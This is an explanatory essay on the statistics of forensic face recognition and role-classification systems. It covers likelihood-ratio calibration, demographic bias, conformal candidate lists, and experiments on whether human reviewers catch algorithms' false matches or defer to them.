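A rougher check needs no logarithms. According to *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022), in 100 comparisons where the claim is false, a calibrated system should give a misleading ratio of ten or more about ten times, and a ratio of 100 or more about once. If 30 out of 100 pairs of strangers get a ratio of ten or more, the system overstates its evidence.

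### How good are the ratios in practice?

Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, wanted more labelled surveillance images than any real collection offered, so he generated 4,991 artificial people and rendered them as passport photographs, degraded security-camera stills and simulated video. A commercial system used in forensic work had a Cllr of 0.127 on the stills and 0.347 on the video. At a threshold where it wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of strangers, it missed 17 per cent of true matches in the stills and 44 per cent in the video.

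A calibration fitted on artificial stills seems to work on real faces. Geradts applied one to real surveillance photographs of 130 people, after adjusting each score by comparison with a reference set of artificial faces. The Cllr was 0.020, almost as good as the 0.018 from a calibration fitted on the real photographs. However, he chose this combination after comparing several, so it may do worse on other cameras.

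*Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues, 2024) reports results on 17 comparisons from a European proficiency test in which examiners compare mugshots with security video. The 18 human participants had a Cllr of 0.46. The ArcFace algorithm had a Cllr close to 1, which made it almost useless for these videos. QMagFace reached 0.26 when the researchers gave more weight to the better frames, and 0.13 when they paired frames with similar pose and other attributes. With so few comparisons and so many methods tried, the 0.13 probably overstates how well QMagFace performs.

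In the same study, calibrating on images with the same attributes as those in the case worked better than calibrating on random images. Sharpening the faces with a program that fills in missing detail made the ratios worse, possibly because the program invented features that the real person did not have.

Human examiners can be badly calibrated too. They often report phrases such as "strong support", which published scales tie to likelihood ratios of at least 1,000 or 10,000. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) estimated the likelihood ratios for such opinions from examiners' answers about pairs whose true status was known. In one US study, 30 of 57 examiners gave a same-person pair the strongest rating, "strong support", but the pair's estimated likelihood ratio was only about 27. The highest ratio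 was about 50 in the European tests and about 500 in the other tests they analysed.

Many of these pairs were deliberately hard, and the method pools many examiners' answers, so a higher number may be right for a skilled examiner comparing two clear photographs. But none of the tests supports a scale on which "strong support" means 1,000 or more.

### When the calibration no longer fits

A calibration that is accurate in the laboratory can be wrong for a photograph taken under different conditions. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) makes this point about written evidence, where the calibration texts must reflect the conditions of the case and the examiner has to decide which texts do.

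Image quality can greatly affect face matching. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, searched galleries of mugshots of Black men, using sharp probes and artificially degraded ones. With sharp probes, a threshold of 0.495 almost perfectly separated people who were in the gallery from people who were not. When the probes were reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, the same threshold detected fewer than 2 per cent of the people who were in the gallery. The best threshold for these images was about 0.3, but it was right in only 63 to 72 per cent of searches. Recalibrating for poor images can make the probabilities honest, but it cannot recover the lost detail.

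They had more success with a method that ignores the scores. They searched with ten copies of one algorithm, trained from different starting points, and counted the person as present only if all ten ranked the same individual first. On the worst images this found only 28 to 46 per cent of the people who were in the gallery, but when the ten copies agreed about someone who was there, their shared top match was the right person at least 97 per cent of the time. From the published figures, agreement was roughly 12 to 36 times as common when the person was in the gallery as when the person wasn't, across all the image qualities tested. That likelihood ratio is useful, and it changes much less with blur than a score does. However, the galleries held at most about 13,000 people, and in a gallery of millions the ten copies might agree on a lookalike more often.

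Ageing lowers the scores of true matches. A laboratory that calibrates on photographs taken a few weeks apart will therefore read a middling score as evidence against a match, even though that score may be normal for two photographs of the same man taken ten years apart. None of these studies measured the size of this error. Geradts acknowledges that his results for true matches are too optimistic because his artificial people hardly age.

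A new algorithm needs a new calibration, and an upgrade that reduces the average error may still leave some people worse off. The newest algorithm Geradts tested had the best Cllr on stills but the largest differences between ethnic groups on video. Software settings can also distort the test. At its default setting, the commercial system failed to find a face in 22 per cent of his images, mostly small faces from stills and video, so a laboratory that discarded those images would calibrate only on the easier ones.

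Relatives and lookalikes are another problem, because calibration usually compares the suspect with random strangers. When Geradts generated pairs of lookalikes, 7 to 9 per cent received a likelihood ratio above 100 in favour of a match. Slooten and Meester's formula assumes that nobody else in the database is related to the culprit, so it can mislead if the database includes the culprit's brother.

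### One curve for everyone

A single calibration for all ethnic groups can be right on average and wrong for each group. In Geradts's artificial images, where a ratio of 1,000 was right for the average group, the right ratio was about 470 for Indonesian faces and 2,600 for Northern European faces. These errors don't show up in the overall Cllr, because it averages over everyone.

He found that the errors ran in the same direction in two collections of real faces, where a single calibration overstated the evidence against Indian people and understated it against white people. The gap between the most overstated and most understated groups was roughly six- to fifteen-fold in one collection and about twofold in the other, which had better photographs. Using a second image generator also roughly halved the gap in the artificial faces. The bias therefore seems real, but nobody can tell from these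 averages how large it is in a particular case.

*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) found a similar problem with real photographs. Its reliability diagrams show that one shared curve overstates the probability of a match for Asian faces and understates it for white faces.

Fitting a separate curve for each group did not improve the overall Cllr in Geradts's tests, and it requires the examiner to know and verify the suspect's group. Brown and Russell instead let the curve depend on where the two faces lie in the algorithm's space of templates, so nobody has to specify the suspect's group. On a benchmark of four ethnic groups, with false matches held at one in 1,000, a version of their method raised the share of true matches found from 61.7 to 64.9 per cent with one algorithm but lowered it from 49.6 to 46.6 per cent with another.

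### Lists with a guaranteed hit rate

A system could return a list of candidates that contains the right person in, say, at least 90 per cent of searches, instead of giving each candidate a probability. Conformal prediction can produce such lists, and it does not require the algorithm's own probabilities to be correct.

Suppose police have 99 past searches for which they know who the right person was. For each, they calculate how unusual a match he was, for example by how low a probability the algorithm gave him. They rank the 99 results from least to most unusual and take the 90th as the cut-off. In a new search, they list everyone who is no more unusual than the cut-off. If the new search is like the old ones, the right person is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so he makes the list at least 90 per cent of the time. The length of the list may vary with the quality of the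 photograph, from one name for a clear photograph to fifty for a poor one.

The new search must be like the old ones, a condition called exchangeability. This means that shuffling the new case in among the old ones would make no statistical difference. The condition fails if the system is calibrated on passport photographs and then used to search with blurry video, or if the algorithm is changed and the system isn't recalibrated.

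Even when the condition holds, 90 per cent is an average over the whole run of searches. If four fifths of searches are for people in a group where the list works 95 per cent of the time, the list could work as little as 70 per cent of the time for everyone else and still meet the guarantee. A list with a single name on it also doesn't mean that this person is 90 per cent likely to be the culprit, because some kinds of list may be wrong far more often than others.

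The ordinary method also fails if the right answer may be someone the system has never seen. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this is true of half of new cases. A list of known people can then include the right person at most half the time, whatever rate its makers promised.

Their solution is to add a "joker" to the list, a symbol that stands for every unseen person. The simplest version of their method decides when to include it by counting the people who have appeared only once in the data. If 40 of the last 100 cases involved such a person, the chance that the next case involves somebody new is about 40 per cent, because a stream of cases full of one-off appearances probably has many more new people to come. For police, the joker would mean "or somebody not in this gallery", the same answer that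 fixed the million-face example. To estimate how often it is needed, they would have to keep records of the searches that found nobody as well as the successful ones.

### Roles without an answer key

All these methods need cases with known answers, which are hard to get when a system classifies people's roles. SKYNET had only seven known couriers, far too few to fit or test a calibration curve, and little has been published on calibrating such systems.

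More labels won't help if they come from the same intelligence as the prediction. Suppose a classifier flags 100 men because of whom they phone, and 60 of them are militants. Analysts check the list by looking at the men's phone contacts. They confirm all 60 militants, but also wrongly confirm 30 of the other 40, whose contacts look just as suspicious. The classifier appears to be 90 per cent accurate. A calibration fitted to those labels would produce a perfect reliability diagram and give each flagged man a 90 per cent probability of being a militant, when only 60 per cent of them are. Lavender's reported 90 per cent accuracy could have arisen this way.

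The people whose true status is known are not a random sample. An agency is more likely to learn the truth about someone it arrests and questions than about someone it ignores or kills. If it investigates only people with high scores, it learns nothing about the militants who scored low. Changing definitions also cause problems. Labels collected when "militant" meant a member of the armed wing cannot be used to calibrate a score after the military begins to count police officers.

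A better test would take a random sample of people across the whole range of scores. Analysts who had not seen the scores would then judge each person's role from separate evidence, such as captured membership lists. This would be slow, because to be reasonably confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the people on a list are there by mistake, they would have to check about 300 of them and find no mistakes. The captured lists may be out of date or incomplete, and if the analysts' verdicts are wrong one time in ten, even a perfect classifier will seem to be wrong about one time in ten. An agency without such a test can still rank phones by how closely they resemble the examples, but it has no basis for stating the probability that a particular person has the suspected role.

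## Can a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Without a reliable probability, police and armed forces depend on a reviewer to catch wrong identifications. A reviewer who can't see that two faces belong to different people won't catch the mistake, however little he trusts the software. Much of the worry about reviewers concerns a different problem, that they will defer to the machine.

Matching strangers' faces is hard, though people may not realise it because they recognise their friends so easily. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had 30 Australian passport officers compare students standing at the officers' desks with photographs taken a few days earlier. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else, even though the researchers chose the lookalikes from only about 17 people of each sex. Long-serving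 officers did no better than recent recruits, possibly because officers rarely find out whether their decisions were right.

### Eight faces on a screen

Reviewing a candidate list is harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues used commercial software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs and showed participants the eight closest faces. Half the lists included an older photograph of the person sought, taken almost ten years earlier on average for adults. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or reject all eight.

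Untrained participants were right 47.6 per cent of the time, and passport staff who used the software in their daily work 48.1 per cent. Both groups did much better than the 11 per cent expected from guessing among the nine possible answers, but slightly worse than the 50 per cent they would have scored by rejecting every list without looking.

Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1 per cent. They missed the right person about as often as everyone else but picked the wrong person less often, which matters more when a pick can lead to an arrest. With only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is uncertain, and the advantage may come as much from talent as from training. Individual passport officers scored between 20 and 85 per cent, so a police force could probably gain a lot by testing its reviewers and choosing the best.

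*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants found the right person in about 45 per cent of the lists that included that person, and correctly rejected about 45 per cent of the lists that did not. Suppose police reviewers did equally well, and the culprit was on the list in 40 of 100 searches. They would correctly name 18 culprits and wrongly name 33 strangers from the other 60 lists. At most 35 per cent of the people they named would be culprits, and counting wrong picks from the lists that included the culprit would lower that share.

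### False matches from four current algorithms

The software in that experiment is more than a decade old. In 2026, Edakoth and colleagues published a test, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, of whether people can spot the false matches that current commercial algorithms make. They ran four algorithms on good passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people. For each algorithm, they set four thresholds, at which it wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million. These thresholds divided the false matches into three bands, from those that only a loose threshold would accept to those that even a strict one would accept. After removing twins, they took the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers from each band.

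The reviewers were 801 untrained volunteers, who had no time limit. Each judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing strangers and three showing the same person, on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. Reviewers did not see the algorithm's decision or score, so the results measure their unaided judgement. Edakoth and colleagues counted "not sure" as "different". The middle figure in the second column below is calculated from the sensitivity and bias they report.

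| How often the algorithm wrongly matches strangers | False matches that reviewers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Reviewers caught about 91 per cent of the false matches in the loosest band and 79 per cent in the strictest. The paper says at one point that detection fell by more than half, but in fact the share of false matches accepted more than doubled. Both d′ and the bias figure, c, are lower in the last row because reviewers accepted a larger share of the false matches while the hit rate in the formulas stayed the same. The lower c doesn't mean that reviewers became readier to say "match", since they saw the pairs in random order and did not know which band each came from.

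Reviewers recognised only 67 per cent of the true matches that the algorithms had scored above the strictest threshold. In this band, they answered "same person" only about 3.2 times as often for a true match as for a false one. A detective who was 50 per cent confident of a match would become about 76 per cent confident after that answer and about 29 per cent confident after any other. A review of this quality is useful evidence but far from conclusive.

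A stricter threshold still leaves fewer mistakes overall. Suppose an algorithm compares 10 million pairs of strangers. If the threshold allows one false match in 1,000, the algorithm makes 10,000 mistakes, and reviewers like these would accept roughly 880 of them. If it allows one in 100,000, the algorithm makes 100 mistakes, and they would accept about 21. The first figure is probably too high, because the reviewers saw only the hardest pairs in each band, but the difference is large. Police should not loosen a threshold to make the reviewer's job easier, but with a stricter one they should expect the reviewer to catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

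Reviewers' performance also varied by algorithm, although all four algorithms were similarly accurate on their own. In the strictest band, reviewers accepted an estimated 17 per cent of the false matches from two algorithms and about 29 per cent from the worst, based on the published sensitivity and bias. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that agencies should test how well people can check an algorithm before they buy it. That seems sensible, but the comparison rests on only three pairs of strangers per algorithm in each band. One unusually similar pair could make an algorithm seem much harder to check than it is, and testing more reviewers on the same pairs would not fix that.

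Trained examiners would probably do better than the reviewers in this test, but police conditions are harder in other respects. Security footage is lower in quality than a passport photograph, and a gallery of millions contains closer lookalikes than a collection of 2,000 people. Three quarters of the pairs in the test showed two different people, which may also have made reviewers more likely to answer "different".

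### Why the mistakes that remain are hard to see

A weak algorithm makes some mistakes that anyone can see, such as matching two men with quite different noses. Improving the algorithm or raising the threshold removes many of these first. The strangers who still match tend to look alike, so the mistakes left for the reviewer to catch are the hardest to spot.

*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) points out that an algorithm may miss a true match because of an injury, make-up or a mask, which a person can see and allow for. A reviewer at a passport gate can therefore often help a traveller whom the machine has wrongly rejected. A reviewer in a police search rarely gets the chance, because a culprit whom the software has ranked too low doesn't appear on the screen.

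Pairs of face photographs that are difficult for an algorithm aren't always difficult for people. Carragher and Hancock compared an algorithm's similarity scores with the accuracy of 383 people on the same pairs. When both photographs showed the same person, the correlation was 0.56, so people tended to do worse on pairs with low scores. When they showed different people, it was only −0.27, and people could easily tell apart some pairs that had high scores. A reviewer may also notice a scar or a tattoo that the software ignored. Reviewers could therefore be of some help, if there is a good way to combine their judgement with the algorithm's output.

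### Averaging two judgements

A person and the machine can judge separately and have their answers averaged, which researchers call fusion. This works best when the two make different mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) found that forensic examiners, neural networks and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, reached similarly high accuracy in different ways. Examiners were slow and careful and favoured neither answer, while super-recognisers were fast and confident and leaned towards "same person", which is risky when the answer may lead to an arrest.

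In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) worked out when averaging judgements helps. They used ratings of 84 pairs of faces by 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, and put an algorithm's similarity scores on the same scale. They measured accuracy as the chance that a judge rates a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

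The algorithm scored 0.947. Averaging its answers with a person's generally beat either one alone if their scores were within about 0.09 of each other, so someone who scored 0.86 could still improve the result. Most people further behind made the result less accurate than the algorithm's own, because the average gave their weaker judgement equal weight. When the researchers averaged everyone with the algorithm, the mean score rose to 0.962, but about a quarter of the partnerships did worse than the algorithm alone. When they averaged only the people whose scores were close enough and otherwise used the algorithm's answer, the mean was 0.969 and no partnership did worse than the algorithm.

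They used the same answers to choose the cut-off and to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller for new people. A bigger limitation is that the algorithm dates from 2015. The newer one that Carragher and Hancock used made no mistakes on a longer version of the same test, so no partner could have improved on it there. On photographs hard enough that a current algorithm makes mistakes, many reviewers may be so much less accurate than the algorithm that they can't help.

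### Letting a person overrule the machine

At police forces and border agencies, the machine usually answers first, and a reviewer who knows its answer makes the final decision. Mueller and colleagues note that the person and machine together outperform either one alone only if the person corrects the machine's mistakes and accepts its answer when their own would be wrong.

Averaging the software's score with a reviewer's can work better than giving the reviewer the final say, as an invented example shows. Suppose 0 means certainly different people, 1 means certainly the same person, and anything above 0.5 counts as a match. The software gives two lookalikes 0.6, and a reviewer who notices that their ears differ gives them 0.1. The average is 0.35, correctly a non-match. The software then gives 0.95 to two pictures of one man taken ten years apart, and the reviewer, put off by the grey hair,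 gives them 0.4. The average is about 0.68, correctly a match. A reviewer with the final say would get the first pair right and the second wrong, because the reviewer's mild doubt would override the software's near certainty.

Carragher and Hancock tested this arrangement in five experiments. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 after seeing a simulated algorithm's answers. The real algorithm made no errors on these photographs, so the researchers made some of the simulated answers wrong, mostly on the pairs closest to the real algorithm's threshold.

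With help from an algorithm that was right 97.6 per cent of the time, people's accuracy rose from 75.5 to 83.5 per cent. The algorithm made two mistakes in 84 pairs, while the average person using it made about 14. At least about 12 of those must have come from overruling correct answers, although the researchers had told everyone how accurate the algorithm was. Showing people the similarity score as well made no significant difference. With an algorithm that was 92.9 per cent accurate, people reached 84 per cent. In every experiment with an accurate algorithm, people who had the final say were less accurate on average than the algorithm alone.

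In the last experiment, the researchers made the machine wrong only on pairs that at least 89 per cent of people had judged correctly alone. They expected people to fix these mistakes and beat the machine's accuracy of 90.5 per cent, but people averaged 82.9 per cent, and their accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the machine's answer was wrong. A more encouraging result for human review is that an algorithm that was right only 54.8 per cent of the time did not lower people's accuracy, even when they didn't know how poor it was. They seem to have noticed that many of its answers were wrong.

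Some people do much better than these averages. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that 160 people averaged 91.3 per cent with help from a machine that was 95 per cent accurate, but a few got every pair right. People's confidence in their own ability was not significantly related to how well they did, so it is a poor way to find the best performers.

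Reviewers can still defer to the machine after giving their own answer first, if they are allowed to change it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw each pair of face photographs for two, five or ten seconds, answered, saw the machine's answer and answered again. Their overall accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, still well below the machine's 92.3 per cent. On the pairs the machine got wrong, many people gave up a correct first answer, and accuracy fell by 31 to 45 per cent of its starting level. They could not look at the photographs again before their second answer, though a real reviewer usually could.

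Researchers can keep the first answers and average those. An ordinary police search has no independent first answer to keep, because the reviewer knows that the software chose every face on the list.

### When the picture is poor

Most of these experiments used reasonably clear photographs. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) tested how many pixels a reviewer needs. Its 100 untrained participants viewed 320 pairs of mugshots, with one picture in each pair shrunk until the pupils were 30 to 5 pixels apart. According to US forensic guidance, face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128. Certainty in the table is an average that counts a definite answer as 100, a "probably" as 50 and "unsure" as 0.

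| Pixels between the pupils | People's accuracy | People's certainty | ArcFace's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79 | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 79 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78 | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 71 | 26.6% |

At 10 pixels people were right about half the time, yet they were almost as certain as at 30, so a reviewer's confidence doesn't reliably show when a picture is too poor to use. (Accuracy could drop below 50 per cent because the researchers apparently counted "unsure" as wrong.) ArcFace was far more accurate than people down to 10 pixels, but its accuracy then fell sharply. At 5 pixels it wrongly matched about two thirds of the strangers. People were slightly more accurate at that size, but not accurate enough to reliably correct its mistakes.

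The exact limits will vary. The researchers tested only 64 pairs at each size, using good photographs they had shrunk. A frame from a shop camera may also have glare and a face turned away. A sensible rule would require the probe image to meet a minimum quality before anyone runs a search, since neither the software nor the reviewer is reliable below that level.

Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit shows how a reviewer can misjudge a poor image. Merino and colleagues describe the search, drawing on an expert report in his lawsuit. The analyst noted the image was poor but still found "several features that were consistent" with Williams. Two algorithms had searched about 49 million photographs, and each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams came ninth on one list but was not on the other. His current licence photograph was also among those searched, but it was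 on neither list.

If Williams had been the thief, his newer photograph should have matched at least as well as his old one. Its absence from the results was only weak evidence, because a poor probe image can give a true match a low score. But the analyst could have noticed it without any skill at comparing faces, and it was probably more informative than another look at the blurred face.

### What can a reviewer of a role classification check?

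A reviewer can check a face match by comparing the two pictures, but can't tell that a man is a courier just by looking at his phone records. For a judgment like that, the reviewer usually gets a score and a summary of the reasons for it, and those reasons may be the same data the software used to calculate the score.

Suppose software flags every man who has changed phones four times and shares a chat group with a suspected militant. The reviewer then reads a summary that gives those same two facts about one of the men. He may find them suspicious, but they are equally true of every innocent man on the list. He cannot tell from them which men are militants, even if he spends 20 minutes on the summary instead of the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer described.

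A human reviewer can catch some mistakes in the data. A phone may have a new owner, two people may share a name, or a chat group may turn out to be for parents at a school. To find these mistakes, the reviewer needs the underlying records, with dates and sources, and enough time to read them.

A reviewer can also look for an innocent explanation. The NSA's software gave a high score to Ahmad Zaidan. An analyst who looked him up would have learned that he was a journalist, which would have explained his travels and contacts, though it would not have proved that he had no other role. This check is impossible in a signature strike, where there is no name to look up.

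The best review would use evidence that the software did not have, such as a captured membership list or a source who knows the man. As with faces, an analyst who formed his own view from that evidence before seeing the score would add more than an analyst who started with the score and looked for reasons to agree.

An agency would also struggle to find out which of its reviewers were accurate. Edakoth and colleagues could mark every answer because they knew who was in each photograph, but an agency rarely has confirmed answers about people's roles. The passport officers whom White and colleagues studied in 2014 rarely learned whether they had been right, and years of practice had not made them better. An officer who approves air strikes may learn even less, because the people killed cannot report that they were misidentified.

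## How should the uncertainty be shown?

The same search result can look damning or feeble, depending on how the screen presents it. Take the earlier example of a score of 0.6 with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which left a 9 per cent chance that the two pictures showed the same man. A designer could show that result in at least eight ways:

| Display | What the reviewer would see | What could go wrong |
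|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Match" | A close call looks the same as a clear one |
| Raw score | 0.6 | It looks like a 60 per cent chance |
| Calibrated probability | 9 per cent | It depends on starting odds that somebody had to choose |
| Likelihood ratio | 1,000 times as probable if this is the same man | It is easily mistaken for odds of 1,000 to 1 that he is the culprit |
| Words | "Strong support" | It sounds conclusive, and nobody can calculate with it |
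| Ranked list | First of 20 faces | Somebody always comes first, even if the culprit is not in the gallery |
| Unranked list | One of 20 faces in random order | The reviewer loses the software's best guess and needs more time |
| List with "none of these" | 20 faces and a way to reject them all | The reviewer may still pick the closest lookalike |

Robert Dillon's 93 per cent was apparently a raw score with a percentage sign, so it looked like a probability without being one.

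A real probability is easier to use than a likelihood ratio, but it can lead to double counting. If the starting odds already allow for the fact that a man lives 300 miles away, a detective who lowers the probability because of the distance counts it twice. A likelihood ratio avoids this by leaving the rest of the case to the detective, who then has to multiply the starting odds by the ratio. The screen could show the result for a few starting probabilities. With a ratio of 1,000, for example, a 1 in 100 chance becomes a 91 per cent chance.

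These arguments rest on reasoning. The experiments that most closely resemble what police would see on a screen compared verdicts, scores and lists, but none gave reviewers a calibrated probability, a likelihood ratio or a verbal scale.

### A verdict or a score

Mueller and colleagues compared showing people a bare verdict from face-matching software with showing them a score. They used 160 pairs of male faces, chosen to reflect London's ethnic mix, and recruited Londoners online to judge them. Only 16 pairs, or 10 per cent, showed two different men. The researchers told participants this and that the software was over 99.9 per cent accurate on similar tests. Participants rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then saw the software's output and rated the pair again. One group of 54 people saw a score from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5.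 Another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

Both kinds of output improved people's sensitivity (their ability to tell matches from mismatches) by about the same amount, but people who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match". Nobody got every pair right, although they could have done so by copying the software.

Two reviewers who are equally good at telling true matches from strangers can still make different errors. Suppose each judges 1,000 pairs, of which 900 show the same person and 100 show strangers, and each has a sensitivity of 1.5. The first leans neither way, and the second leans towards "match" with a bias of −0.5. The first gets 77 per cent of the pairs right and wrongly matches 23 pairs of strangers. The second gets 86 per cent right but wrongly matches 40. Leaning towards "match" raises the second reviewer's accuracy because most of the pairs are true matches.

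Showing only the verdict also made people overconfident about close calls. People who saw scores changed their ratings a lot when the score was far from the threshold and much less when it was near. For true matches, the correlation between the score and the change in rating was 0.68 for people who saw scores and −0.11, close to zero, for people who saw only verdicts. The verdict-only group was therefore as reassured by a pair that barely passed the threshold as by one that passed easily.

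It is less clear that the verdict caused the lean towards "match". Mueller and colleagues had another 111 people judge the same pairs without software. Those people leaned towards "match" about as much as the verdict group, and more than the score group. Perhaps anyone who sees a long run of true matches starts to expect them, and the scores partly prevented this. The comparison is loose because the 111 people rated each pair for similarity before judging it. The researchers also ran the score and verdict experiments one after the other instead of randomly assigning people to them.

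The larger limitation is that the software made no mistakes on these faces, so the experiment couldn't test whether a score near the threshold helps people notice that the machine is wrong. Ng (2024), in *Optimizing face-matching with artificial intelligence (AI) through trust calibration*, tested scores beside incorrect verdicts. The scores did not help people adjust their trust and had no effect on their decisions. Carragher and Hancock also found no extra benefit from adding a score to a verdict. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this was because those participants could answer only "same" or "different", which would hide a change in confidence.

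### Scores assigned at random

Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the similarity score, but Stewart and Kukucka (2025) argue in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the most cautious design would hide it.

In one study, 149 Americans recruited online acted as facial examiners. One task had them compare a surveillance image of an armed robber with three candidates that a search had supposedly found. None of the three was the robber. The screen showed confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers had assigned to the candidates at random.

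Participants rated the face with a score of 98 as most similar to the robber, giving it an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the face with a score of 90 and 3.2 for the face with a score of 84. But the scores did not affect whom they picked. Of the 110 people who chose somebody, 34.5 per cent chose the face with the 98, 31.8 per cent the 90 and 33.6 per cent the 84.

With 110 choices, sampling error alone could have hidden a moderate effect, since the true share choosing the man scored 98 could be anywhere from about 26 to 43 per cent. All three scores also sound high. If a reviewer takes 84 as good evidence of a match, the scores may have made all three men look guilty without favouring one of them. About 74 per cent of participants picked an innocent man, but the study had no group without scores, so we don't know how many would have done so anyway.

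Even the effect on similarity ratings may not be due to the scores. The first candidate always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, so people may have given higher ratings to the faces they saw first. Only 21 of the 149 participants passed the attention check as the researchers had planned to apply it, but the analysis included all 149.

In a second task, biographical details did affect whom people picked, although they had less effect than the scores on how alike the faces looked. Participants compared a robber with three innocent men and read that one had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The researchers again matched details to faces at random. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 43 chose the man described as having committed similar crimes, and 22 chose the man described as being in prison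 at the time, which would have ruled him out. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some people noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates.

These results aren't enough to conclude that stories influence people's choices and numbers don't. The first task used faces of white men and the second used faces of black men. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare. Each task also used only one set of faces.

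### How much do the two experiments disagree?

The two findings conflict less than the two recommendations do. In both experiments, people seem to have judged two faces more alike when the score was higher. Mueller and colleagues count this as good use of the software because their scores were real and the software was always right. Stewart and Kukucka used random scores and only innocent candidates, so they count it as bias.

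Differences between the tasks explain much of the remaining difference in results. In the first experiment, 90 per cent of the pairs were true matches, as at a passport desk, so a high score was nearly always right. In the second, the culprit was never on the list, so a score could only mislead. In police searches, the culprit is only sometimes in the gallery. Whether a score helps therefore depends on how often the right person is present, and participants in the second experiment had no information about that.

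Mueller and colleagues compared a score with a verdict, while Stewart and Kukucka compared a high score with a slightly lower one. Neither team tested a candidate list with real scores against the same list without them. A police force would need the results of that test before choosing between the two.

There is stronger evidence against showing only a verdict than for showing a raw score. A verdict doesn't distinguish a close call from a clear one, and people who see only verdicts treat the two alike. But hiding the software's output permanently would withhold useful information, because the software is more accurate than most reviewers on reasonably clear photographs. Stewart and Kukucka's second proposal, to reveal the scores only after the reviewer has recorded a decision, looks better than always showing or always hiding them.

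The same reasoning applies to biographical details. If a man was in prison on the night of a robbery, he should not be arrested for it, so a detective should check for this before doing anything else. An examiner comparing his face with the robber's should not be told, because it is irrelevant to whether the faces match.

### The first face on the list

Even without scores, a ranked list shows the reviewer which face the software rated the closest match. The best evidence on how ranking affects professionals comes from fingerprint examination. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) sent lists of 10 or 20 candidate prints to 23 working examiners in their normal casework, and the examiners did not know they were in a study. They compared 160 marks of poor or medium quality with every print on the lists, making 55,200 comparisons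 in all.

In the first experiment, the researchers placed the true match at the top of some lists and lower down in others, and left it out of most. Examiners spent longer on a true match at the top than on the same print further down. Overall, they did not miss significantly more matches in the lower positions, but when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss a match that was not at the top.

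The 49 false identifications clustered in the first two places, and still did after the researchers removed 37 that may have been slips of the mouse. Some occurred when the true match was further down the same list. The software had ranked the wrong prints by similarity, so those near the top were also the best lookalikes. Dror and Wertheim therefore go a little too far when they take these errors as proof that position, and not likeness, was responsible.

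In a second experiment, with new prints, the researchers shuffled some of the lists so that a print's position and score were unrelated to how well it matched. The odds that an examiner would miss a true match were about 1.5 times as high with the shuffled lists. Shuffling had roughly halved the average score shown beside the true matches, and the examiners seem to have trusted those scores. A third experiment found no clear effect of shuffling on misses.

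The examiners thought the list was ranked as usual, and the false ranking misled some of them, so the result doesn't mean that shuffling a list makes reviewers perform worse. A list that is openly in random order, with no scores, might work quite differently. Stewart and Kukucka favour such lists for face searches, and some fingerprint examiners have proposed them too. Dror and Wertheim declined to recommend them until someone has checked whether the ranking helps examiners more than it biases them.

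Shuffling also makes the review slower. A good algorithm usually puts the right person first if that person is in the gallery. In a shuffled list of 20, a reviewer would reach the right face after about ten comparisons on average. At three minutes each, that takes about half an hour instead of three minutes. If the right person is not in the gallery, a careful reviewer has to check all 20 either way.

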